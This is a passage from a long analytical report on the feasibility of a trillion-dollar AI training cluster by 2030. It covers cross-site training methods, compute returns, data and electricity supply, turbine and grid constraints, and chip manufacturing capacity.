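The distance between sites matters less. In another 2024 analysis, Epoch AI imagined an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber around the major American data centers. Each update requires two trips around the loop, which take 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

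### Synchronizing less often

A developer without a dedicated fiber network can have its sites exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites combine their changes into one update. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), sites can go up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts the bandwidth they need by up to 500 times and makes the model only slightly worse.

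The quality loss grows with the number of sites. A run split across eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much computing to reach the same quality as a run at one site. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate, a run across 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much. For a cluster worth hundreds of billions of dollars, spending $410 million on fiber would be far cheaper than buying the extra computing.

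Infrequent synchronization may be more useful as protection against broken hardware. In ordinary data-parallel training, every chip waits for all the others, so one failure can stop the whole run. If each chip failed once a year, a cluster of 2.4 million chips would have a failure every 13 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a version in which separate groups of chips, called learners, train at their own pace without waiting for each other. A central program collects parts of their models, gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back updates. If a learner breaks down, the others keep training.

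The researchers simulated failures at a rate of one per chip per year and measured the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. They compared their method with "elastic" training, the approach Google uses for Gemini, which drops the broken part of the cluster and continues after a short pause.

| Chips in the simulation | Elastic training, one group | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
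| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 86% |

A trillion dollars spent on Nvidia's Rubin racks would buy about 6.4 million GPUs, more than the largest simulation included. The researchers found that a system with 16 learners loses about as much time as a single group with a sixteenth of the chips. By that rule, 6.4 million chips split among 16 learners would do useful work about three-quarters of the time.

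Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), makes the advantage look larger by comparing 88% useful time with 27% for a system without elasticity. The figure with elasticity is 58%. Models trained this way scored about as well as conventionally trained ones, but the largest in the paper's comparison had only 9 billion parameters. The method did relatively better as models grew, which is encouraging, but a model with trillions of parameters might behave differently.

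Other researchers would rather improve the network than relax the synchronization of training. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) argues that training should stay as close as possible to ordinary synchronized steps. It proposes putting programmable chips in the long-distance network to add up the updates and copy the result to every site.

### Training across sites so far

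Google has the strongest public record of training one model in several places. It trained Gemini 2.5 on multiple groups of 8,960 of its TPU chips in more than one data center, and all the groups synchronized at every step, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but each delayed it by only tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more under the older system. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that about 93% of the run's time went into useful training, compared with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0.

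Google has not said how many groups it used. Epoch AI estimates 2 to 20 groups, probably in two to four nearby buildings, using 20 to 200 megawatts in total. The 10-gigawatt design would use at least 50 times as much power, and its sites are much farther apart.

Companies have run smaller tests over long distances. In 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with Decoupled DiLoCo across four American regions, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization.

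Companies are now building for this kind of training on a larger scale. GeekWire reported that Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, with a fast fiber network. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it will use them to train new models. Smaller customers can buy something similar. In October 2026 the cloud company WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centers 83 kilometers apart as a single cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*).

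Training over the ordinary internet is much further behind. The start-up Prime Intellect used about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across three continents. Its computers trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. At the end of 2025, the largest runs of this kind still used about 1,000 times less computing than Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. They have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

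### What ten times more computing buys

If a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, ten times as much computing power trains a model about 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much data. Some of a model's training loss is unavoidable, because no one could predict every word of a text. Epoch AI assumes the avoidable part shrinks in inverse proportion to roughly the cube root of the model's size, so each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of what remains.

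It is hard to tell how much a lower loss improves a model's abilities, but Whitfill and colleagues estimate the effect of compute on the time horizon directly. By their figures, ten times the training compute lengthens it about 2.8-fold, or one and a half doublings. That equals about ten months of progress at the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, or about five months at METR's more recent figure of 3.6 months.

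The trillion-dollar run would use about five times as much computing as the 10²⁹ FLOP run that Epoch AI's trend implies for 2030, whose cluster would cost about $200 billion. By the same estimate, five times the computing should roughly double the horizon, so the extra $800 billion would put the developer four to seven months ahead. The lead could be shorter, because gains flattened somewhat for the largest models Whitfill and colleagues studied. But it could still be worth a great deal to a company whose rivals are only months behind.

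Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, yet such companies have remained competitive. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. That suggests a tenfold advantage in computing gives a limited lead. But the smaller companies also learn from the larger ones. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. The comparison therefore understates how much computing a company needs to reach a given capability first.

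Developers use more and more computing for reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Extra computing allows more attempts and harder tasks. The model learns only when the scores differ between attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem it always solves or always fails. If the scoring is unreliable, more attempts eventually stop helping.

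Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume that it runs at 5% to 20% of peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. At 10% of peak, a trillion-dollar cluster would perform only about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, a third of the figure for pre-training. Developers have published too little about their largest reinforcement learning runs for outsiders to estimate how much a tenfold increase in computing power would improve a model, so the case for a trillion-dollar reinforcement learning run is more speculative than the case for a pre-training run of that size.

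### Is there enough data?

At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model size for a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 65 trillion active parameters, trained on 1,300 trillion tokens of text. Training a smaller model with the same computing power, as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, takes about 6,300 trillion tokens. Developers often choose smaller models because they are cheaper to run for customers.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the public web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, 30 times as much as the largest known training sets. Training a model 30 times larger on 30 times more data would take about 900 times more computing power, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the growth rate of the time, developers would have run out of web text in about five years.

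Images and video could add roughly 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for low-quality data and repeated use of the same data, Epoch AI projected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The trillion-dollar run would need a number of tokens within that range, though the smaller-model version would need one in the upper part. The top of the range assumes that models train on the same data ten times and that video is nearly as useful as text. Epoch AI was unsure whether training on images or video improves a model's language skills.

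Existing models can also generate training data for new ones. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the computing power used for its existing one. Epoch AI reasoned that the existing model could write better text if it worked step by step, using about ten times the usual computing power. Generating the whole training set this way would take about as much computing power as the training itself, leaving about half the developer's cluster for training. Models trained on too much generated text get worse, but this is easier to prevent in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

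Developers have moved in this direction since that 2024 estimate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of the text it learns from, so a shortage of web text is less likely to stop a trillion-dollar run than it seemed in 2024. But reinforcement learning also needs tasks and a way to score them. Someone has to create the tasks, and many valuable kinds of work can't be checked automatically, so a shortage of good tasks might limit the run's value.

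### A trillion-dollar fleet need not mean a trillion-dollar run

In 2024 Epoch AI thought a developer might put as much as 80% of its computing into one large run. But Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

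Anthropic's projections for 2025 were similar. It expected to spend $4.1 billion on training models out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI.

Combining the two OpenAI figures gives a rough size for the final run of a trillion-dollar fleet.

1. Research takes about half of the computing, and final runs take 9.6% of research, so final runs take about 5% of the year's total.
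2. If a single 100-day run used that entire share, it would occupy about 18% of the fleet while it lasted.
3. Eighteen percent of a trillion dollars is about $180 billion of hardware. In 2030 this would be about 18 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

This is almost exactly the run that Epoch AI's trend implies for 2030. At the same proportions, a trillion-dollar training cluster would need a fleet worth about $5.7 trillion around it.

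Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs take a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. A developer could also raise that share by pausing other work to make room for an unusually large run. But the 9.6% covered several released models, so the largest single run had a smaller share. To put a whole trillion-dollar fleet on one run, the company would have to stop serving customers and running experiments for three months.

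### Reinforcement learning on scattered sites

Reinforcement learning uses more chip time to generate attempts, which is ordinary inference, than to update the model afterward. When Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way, more than 800 computers took part, and those generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI.

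The sites that generate attempts hardly need to communicate. They send back text, which takes very little bandwidth, and occasionally download a new version of the model. They can keep working with a version two to five updates old, so the download doesn't interrupt them. At 8 bits per parameter, a copy of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model is 576 terabits, which a link with the capacity of the MAREA cable could deliver in about three seconds.

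*TensorHub* (2026) tested a small version of this arrangement, with the model trained in one data center and making its attempts in another. When every GPU fetched the new model over the slow link between the two, each waited 7.8 seconds. When only one pair of GPUs used the link, they fetched the model in 2.5 seconds, and the others then copied it locally in under half a second. The researchers built the system partly because a company's spare inference chips may be in a different data center from its training chips.

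A trillion-dollar run might therefore use one large campus to update the model and dozens of ordinary sites to generate attempts for it to learn from. The campus could be much smaller than the whole cluster, and the other sites could serve customers when demand is high. Manifold's rules for a trillion-dollar cluster would probably allow this.

### The case for one very large run

A larger model can be cheaper to run than a smaller one that reasons for longer. Epoch AI found that letting a model reason step by step improves its answers about as much as ten times more training compute would, but makes each answer about ten times more expensive. If a developer used ten times more training compute instead, the model would be about 3.2 times larger, and each answer would cost about 3.2 times as much for a similar improvement.

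The larger run costs an extra nine times the price of the original run, then cuts the cost of inference (running the model to produce answers) by about 68%. It pays for itself if inference would otherwise cost more than about 13 times as much as the original run. At OpenAI, inference has recently cost about ten times as much as final training runs, so the larger run would not quite pay for itself. It would if inference kept growing faster than training. This estimate treats longer reasoning and larger models as substitutes, but a developer would probably want both, and the most difficult tasks may need both.

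Microsoft's Mark Russinovich argues more simply that training better AI takes ever larger infrastructure. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* quotes him saying this now means "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that." Microsoft sells data center capacity, so it has an interest in the claim, but it has also spent its own money linking sites for training.

The strongest reason to attempt a trillion-dollar run would be a belief that a few months' lead is decisive, for instance because the first company with AI that can do research would use it to pull further ahead. A developer that believed this might accept poor returns per dollar and interrupt its other work. Otherwise, it would probably do better to train its flagship model on a fifth of the chips and spend most of the trillion dollars on experiments and inference.

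## Can enough electricity be supplied?

American power companies could probably supply a 10-gigawatt training cluster by 2030, and might be able to supply a 25-gigawatt one, the size a trillion dollars now buys. They could not supply a 100-gigawatt cluster by then. The country has enough natural gas, and electricity is a small part of a cluster's cost. But turbines, transformers and power lines take longer to get than a data center takes to build, and one of the largest turbine makers has already promised most of its output through 2030.

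### How much electricity a cluster would use

The table compares the electricity a cluster would use running at full power all year with the roughly 4,250 terawatt-hours the United States generated in 2024.

| Cluster | Electricity per year | Share of US generation | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 88 TWh | 2% | Washington State (92 TWh) |
| 30 GW | 263 TWh | 6% | All the world's AI data centers in late 2025 |
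| 100 GW | 876 TWh | 21% | Nine or ten Washington States |

Thirty gigawatts is about New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A 25-gigawatt cluster would use 219 terawatt-hours a year, or 5% of American generation. According to *Situational Awareness*, total American generation had grown by barely 5% in the previous decade, so one such cluster would use about as much electricity as that growth had added.

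Actual consumption would be somewhat lower, because a data center rarely draws its maximum power all year, but power companies still have to build for that maximum.

The cluster would also compete with other data centers for electricity. Data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, twice as much power as in 2018, and EPRI cites projections that their demand could more than double again within about five years. EPRI's own forecast is for more than 50 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States by 2030. Fifty gigawatts running constantly would use about 10% of current American generation. The forecast is based on chip deliveries, hyperscalers' spending and data on individual sites. These three methods give similar answers, which is reassuring, though all three extrapolate from the same investment boom.

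IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that AI data centers worldwide could need 130 gigawatts more by 2030, while forecasts had American generation growing by only 30 gigawatts. It concluded that most new AI data centers would be built abroad unless the United States expanded its power supply faster. Aschenbrenner projected much higher demand, with the whole AI industry's power use equal to 5% of American electricity production in 2026, 20% in 2028 and 100% in 2030, which works out to about 485 gigawatts. The world's AI data centers passed his 2026 figure in late 2025, when their 30 gigawatts of capacity equaled about 6% of American production.

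### From a plot of land to a live connection

A developer that wants to connect to the grid first asks the local utility. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and what it would have to build if they can't. In much of the country a regional grid operator also has to agree, since it runs the high-voltage network. The largest of these operators, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

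New power plants wait in a separate line, called the interconnection queue, while the grid operator studies how each would affect the network. Data center developers often request power in several places for a single project, so grid operators spend time studying data centers that nobody will build.

Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM has proposed replacing the two processes with a single one-year review that studies large customers and new power plants together. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines, has to approve the change.

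A study only identifies what is missing. If a new transmission line is needed, the wait can be very long. IFP wrote of ten-year delays in getting permits for new lines and in connecting power plants to the grid.

Projects also have to wait for equipment. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about 128 weeks, or two and a half years. Supply has been growing, partly through imports. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, received $800 million of American transformer orders that its factories around the world will fill. It also expects to ship about 10,500 units of one common type of switchgear (the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits) in 2026, up from 9,000 in 2025.

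A developer that generates its own power also needs permits to do so. EPRI notes that xAI ran its first Colossus site in Memphis partly on gas generators while it waited for 300 megawatts from the grid. By June 2025 the company faced a legal challenge for operating more than 400 megawatts of turbines without permits.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Building a very large data center | often under two years |
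| Grid study, as PJM proposes it | one year |
| Large transformer | two and a half years |
| Gas plant, with the turbines in hand | two years |
| Large gas turbine ordered in late 2026 | about five to six years |
| New transmission line | up to ten years |
| New large nuclear reactor | about ten years |

Building new transmission lines is the slowest step, but a developer can often avoid it by locating near existing lines or generating power on site. For a very large project that depends on new gas plants, getting the turbines is the slowest step it can't avoid.

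### Aschenbrenner's case for gas

Aschenbrenner thought natural gas could power even the 100-gigawatt cluster. He based this on the Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania, which were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day.

1. Burning that much gas releases heat at a rate of about 455 gigawatts.
2. Ordinary generators turn about a third of the heat into electricity, which gives 150 gigawatts. Combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, turn about 55% of it into electricity and would produce 250 gigawatts.
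3. A 100-gigawatt cluster would therefore burn between 40% and two-thirds of what the two fields produce.
4. To supply this with new gas, companies would need to drill about 1,200 wells. A rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could finish in ten months.

Forty rigs were already working in the Marcellus when he wrote, down from about 80 in 2019, so adding 40 would only restore the earlier number. American gas production had also more than doubled in a decade. Output from shale wells falls quickly after the first year, so drilling would have to continue for as long as the cluster ran, and the cluster would need new pipelines unless it was near the wells. Still, none of this looks impossible by 2030.

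He expected the power plants to be harder. He estimated that 100 gigawatts would cost about $100 billion and thought companies could build combined-cycle plants in about two years. That construction time assumes the turbines are available.

### The turbine queue

GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract in September 2025. By July 2026 the total was 116 gigawatts, up from 100 three months earlier (GE Vernova, 2026). Of the 116, 53 gigawatts were firm orders and 63 were reservations for production slots. By November the company expected to end 2026 with at least 130 gigawatts, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

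GE Vernova says it has reached a production rate of 20 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, and plans 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If it makes 20 in 2027 and 27 in 2029, its output from 2027 through 2030 will total about 101 gigawatts. One 100-gigawatt cluster would need nearly all of it. The company says it is mostly sold out through 2030, and expects to have sold more than half of its 2031 slots by the end of 2026. The production figures may be optimistic, since it shipped only 3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026.

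In July, data center companies' direct orders made up about 20% of the gigawatts GE Vernova had under contract, or 23 gigawatts, enough to power roughly one trillion-dollar cluster. Data centers' real share is larger, because utilities also buy turbines to serve them. But the other buyers, in 26 countries, also need their turbines, and many signed contracts years ago.

Other manufacturers offer some relief. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries is modernizing its turbine production to meet demand from AI data centers, ServerNews reports. But Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, puts the wait for the largest turbines at six years, which suggests GE Vernova's competitors also have little spare capacity. He also counts more than 250 gigawatts of planned gas plants in the United States, many of which can't get turbines by 2030.

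Turbine prices have also risen. GE Vernova's orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more than those of late 2025, and ServerNews reports that the company expects its average price per kilowatt for 2026 to be almost 50% above 2025. Turbines are only part of a plant's cost, so these increases don't raise the total by the same percentage. Aschenbrenner's $100 billion estimate was probably too low, but the price matters much less to his argument than the delivery dates.

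### Generating power on site

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a data center generates on site and uses without passing it through the public grid. In 2024, IFP considered this the most practical way to build 5-gigawatt clusters within five years, because it avoids waiting for new power lines. Developers have since adopted this approach on a large scale. Dubach lists a 5-gigawatt gas project in West Texas by Microsoft, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1, and a $5 billion commitment to on-site turbines by the pipeline company Williams. The plans for OpenAI's Ohio campus also rely on new gas plants.

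Smaller turbines are easier to get. Aeroderivative turbines, which are based on aircraft engines, made up 16 of the 29 gas turbines that GE Vernova shipped in the second quarter of 2026, though they burn more fuel per unit of electricity than large combined-cycle plants. Some developers use mobile gas generators or fuel cells instead. Utility Dive reported in late 2025 that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw these as little threat to its turbines because they cost more per megawatt and use more expensive fuel. He expected large turbines to win out in the 2030s because of their better economics. Strazik has a financial interest in that view, but he is probably right about a utility that will run a plant for 30 years. A developer that has invested $40 billion in each gigawatt may care more about getting power two years sooner.

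Sites that generate their own power usually want a grid connection as a backup, but the rules for this are unsettled. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for customers that share a site with a power plant. PJM proposed three kinds of transmission service in January and February, but FERC asked for further changes in April. According to POWER Magazine, the full system probably won't be active until 2027.

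### Nuclear power

Owners have announced plans to restart three closed American reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together they would supply about 2.2 gigawatts, less than a tenth of what a trillion-dollar cluster needs. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

Data centers can also buy the output of working reactors. Amazon bought a campus next to a nuclear plant and planned to use about a gigawatt there. This gets one developer power quickly but adds nothing to the country's supply, so other customers have to replace that power, most likely with gas.

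New reactors will come too late for clusters built by 2030. Aschenbrenner estimated that a large one takes about a decade to build. GE Vernova is working on a small modular reactor in Ontario and has early agreements for others in the United States. Its design produces about 300 megawatts, so a 25-gigawatt cluster would need more than 80 of them. IFP expected small reactors and geothermal plants to supplement on-site gas within a few years and eventually replace it, so they could matter for clusters in the 2030s.

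### Solar panels and batteries

AI data centers need power day and night, so IFP considered solar and wind mostly unsuitable for them, but batteries can solve much of this problem. In a sunny state such as Texas, a solar panel produces about a fifth of its rated power on average, so a site that uses 1 gigawatt around the clock needs about 5 gigawatts of panels. It also needs about 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through the night.

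If panels cost $1 a watt to install and batteries $200 per kilowatt-hour, this comes to $8.6 billion for each gigawatt of steady supply. That is several times the price of a gas plant but about a fifth of the cost of the data center and its chips. A developer can add the panels in stages and doesn't need turbines.

Running a 25-gigawatt cluster on solar and batteries would take 125 gigawatts of panels, about two and a half times what the United States installed in 2024, and 450 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At five to ten acres per megawatt, the panels would cover 1,000 to 2,000 square miles. Several cloudy days in a row would still leave the cluster short of power, so the developer would need backup gas generators or would have to slow the chips down. Solar with batteries therefore looks more useful for supplying part of a cluster than all of it.

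### Using the grid when it has room

Utilities build enough plants and lines to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so the grid has spare capacity at most other times. A data center that agrees to cut its demand during the peak hours could connect without waiting for new plants.

Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take about 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%. The cut would cost a gigawatt site only about $20 million a year, and developers can avoid that cost by switching to batteries or on-site generators.

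The estimate measures spare generation nationwide, but local lines may not be able to deliver 10 gigawatts to one site. A cluster spread over many sites can use this spare capacity much more easily than a single campus can. Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt training run uses it by placing 23 data centers beside existing gas plants.

Grid operators have started to offer faster connections in return for flexibility. The electrical engineer Savalia (2026) argues in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* that customers who are ready to reduce their load will get power first. That is plausible, but few developers have yet shown that they can cut a gigawatt of load on command, and a single training run is awkward to interrupt.

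### Building abroad

Some countries can supply power faster. It is barely a concern in China, where the technology analyst Rui Ma toured AI centers and found that people regarded energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). But American developers won't build their largest clusters there, and Chinese developers have trouble getting enough advanced chips.

The Gulf states are the main alternative. A 5-gigawatt Stargate campus is under construction in the United Arab Emirates, with the first 200 megawatts planned for the third quarter of 2026, according to Dubach. In 2024 the data center company Scala proposed a 5-gigawatt campus in Brazil. Even if both reached full size by 2030, they would together supply only 10 gigawatts.

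Aschenbrenner opposed building such clusters under Gulf governments because he thought they would be easier to seize or spy on. War is another risk. In April, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing, but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

### Can developers outbid everyone else?

AI developers can pay far more for power than other customers, such as factories and households. Doubling an already high electricity price would raise the yearly cost of owning and running an AI site by less than a fifth.

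Waiting for power can cost a developer more than paying a high price for it. Leaving a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin hardware idle for a year wastes about $7.5 billion if the hardware loses 28% of its value in that time. A developer with racks ready to run could therefore pay triple Aschenbrenner's price for a gas plant, an extra $2 billion per gigawatt, and come out ahead if the plant started running a little over three months sooner. Developers try to time chip purchases to match the power supply, though, so when power is late they lose sales and research time rather than the full value of idle chips.

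Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning in December 2025 to argue that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Evidence since then, including the fast build-out of Colossus 2, has mostly supported that argument.

Skeptics reply that money can't buy turbines that factories lack the capacity to make. Even with customers' down payments funding its expansion, GE Vernova will take until 2030 to raise its output from 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. Until then, a developer that pays more mainly moves ahead of someone else, perhaps by buying a utility's slot. A developer that needs 1 gigawatt can nearly always find someone to buy from, but one that wanted 25 gigawatts would have to buy out a large part of the market, and the displaced utilities' customers and regulators would object.

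In *The 100 GW Mirage*, the commentator Powell also points out that AI needs power that is available under all conditions. He thinks the United States would struggle to build 100 gigawatts of such capacity even in a decade. Judging by the turbine figures alone, he is right about the next four years.

### Federal and state rules

In June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large customers or change them. The orders cover data centers and other users above 50 megawatts that connect at more than 69 kilovolts (Wilson and Li 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). FERC asked for faster studies, protection for other customers from paying the newcomers' costs, rules for on-site generation, and new services for customers that can reduce their demand. It also gave the operators 30 days to explain how they would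 ensure enough generation.

All six grid operators responded to FERC with new rules between November 13 and 19, according to Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investment newsletter. He expects the rules to make speculative requests too expensive to keep in the queue. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, stresses how much the plans differ. Several focus on flexible demand or on customers that bring their own generation, and a developer with sites in several regions will have to satisfy several sets of rules.

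FERC has rejected PJM's proposal to cut off large customers that lacked matching new generation when supplies ran short. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported in October that FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. The decision helps developers that want grid power without building plants, but leaves PJM with less protection if their demand outgrows supply.

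States keep much of the authority. Texas runs most of its grid outside FERC's control, and a 2025 state law requires customers of 75 megawatts or more to disclose duplicate requests. The law also lets the grid operator cut power to newly connected customers of that size in an emergency. Ohio regulators approved rules for the utility AEP Ohio that make new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Such terms have little effect on developers that are sure of their plans but discourage speculative projects, which should shorten the queue for everyone else.

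### Bills and neighbors

Data centers can raise other people's bills in two ways. The utility may spread the cost of new lines and substations over all its customers, and growing demand raises the price of electricity and of keeping power plants available. In PJM's auctions, the price for keeping a megawatt of generation available rose from about $29 a day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the next, as plants closed and forecasts of data center demand increased.

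FERC says its orders will protect ratepayers, but consumer advocates from five states complained that its order to PJM doesn't settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). A developer would lose much less by paying the full cost of the upgrades itself than from a political fight that delays the project.

Opposition is more likely to slow a project than to raise its costs much. The planned size of OpenAI's Ohio campus has already shrunk because of concerns about cultural sites. ServerNews reports that SpaceXAI faces a possible $6.1 million fine over construction of a data center in Mississippi and a new court case over gas turbines. The fine is trivial for a project worth tens of billions of dollars, but a court order to turn off the turbines would be significant. A cluster spread over 50 sites would meet more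 local opponents than one campus, but losing to any one of them would do it less harm.

### What looks reachable by 2030

The amounts below are for the whole American industry, except the turbine orders, some of which will go abroad. The amounts overlap, and a single developer could get only part of each.

| Source of power | Rough amount by 2030 |
|---|---|
| GE Vernova turbines that data centers have ordered directly | about 20 GW |
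| Spare capacity at the 23 gas plants in Epoch AI's design | about 10 GW |
| Three restarted reactors | about 2 GW |
| Existing grid, if new customers are flexible | up to 76 GW in theory |

A 10-gigawatt cluster looks feasible if it is spread across several sites. A single campus of that size is much less likely, because the Ohio project, the most advanced such plan, won't be complete until 2032.

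Supplying 25 to 30 gigawatts to one cluster is possible but unlikely. It would take more than half of the growth EPRI expects in total American AI capacity between 2025 and 2030. The developer would have to combine turbines that it or its suppliers have already reserved with spare grid capacity, solar power and perhaps sites abroad, and sign most of the contracts by about 2027. Because of delivery dates, a company that decided in 2028 to build the cluster would have little chance of powering it in time.

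Turbine production would still be the limit on a 100-gigawatt cluster well into the next decade. If GE Vernova made 30 gigawatts of turbines a year and sold half to a single developer, the order would take almost seven years to fill.

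## Can enough chips be made?

Chip makers could probably supply a trillion-dollar training cluster by 2030 if the developer ordered early. At late-2026 prices, the processors would take about eight months of 3-nanometer output from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, and the developer could spread its purchases over several years. A 100-gigawatt cluster would take more than two and a half years of that output, so chip makers could not supply one by 2030 unless nearly every other buyer gave up its share. Memory is already scarce, and a war over Taiwan would stop most production.

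### From silicon to server

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. A factory, or fab, builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer and then cuts it into rectangular pieces called dies. To draw each layer, a lithography machine projects a stencil's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Names such as "3-nanometer" refer to a generation of manufacturing, not to the size of anything on the chip.

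In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said that a 3-nanometer wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, 20 of them with EUV. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip supply chain to AI companies and hedge funds.

Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, which cost $300 million to $400 million each. ASML (2026) put its capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It can't raise that number quickly, because few people can make the parts. One part, the light source, hits each droplet of tin with a laser three times to make it glow. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the roughly 18 mirrors in each machine, probably with fewer than a thousand people. ASML then tests the finished machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

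TSMC uses the machines to make processors. Samsung and Intel are its only real rivals, and both are well behind. A new fab takes two to three years to build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-bandwidth memory, which they build from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A new memory fab takes about two years to build.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory in one unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS, was the main bottleneck in 2023. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that TSMC was raising CoWoS capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 at the end of 2024, and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. At that rate, capacity would reach about 87,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, so TSMC can expand packaging capacity faster than chipmaking capacity.

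Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the chips into servers and racks. This step is the easiest to expand, but about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need attention after installation, according to Patel. Some just need plugging in again, while others go back for repair. Some cloud companies take six months to get new chips working.

| Step | Main makers | Approximate capacity in 2026 | Time to expand |
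|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 65 a year | 30% more in 2027 |
| Processor wafers | TSMC | 150,000 a month at 3 nanometers | two to three years |
| Memory wafers | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2 million a month, all DRAM | two years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 87,000 wafers a month | one to two years |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and others | not a limit | months |

The 3-nanometer figure is a round number that Patel's interviewer used, because TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for each process. *Situational Awareness* described TSMC as increasing its 3-nanometer capacity to 100,000 wafers a month in 2024. The DRAM figure is a rough industry estimate.

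### Wafers for 30 and 100 gigawatts

Patel estimates that filling a gigawatt of IT power with Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers, 6,000 at 5 nanometers and 170,000 of DRAM. These wafer counts determine how many EUV machines are needed.

1. With 20 EUV exposures each, the 3-nanometer wafers need 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
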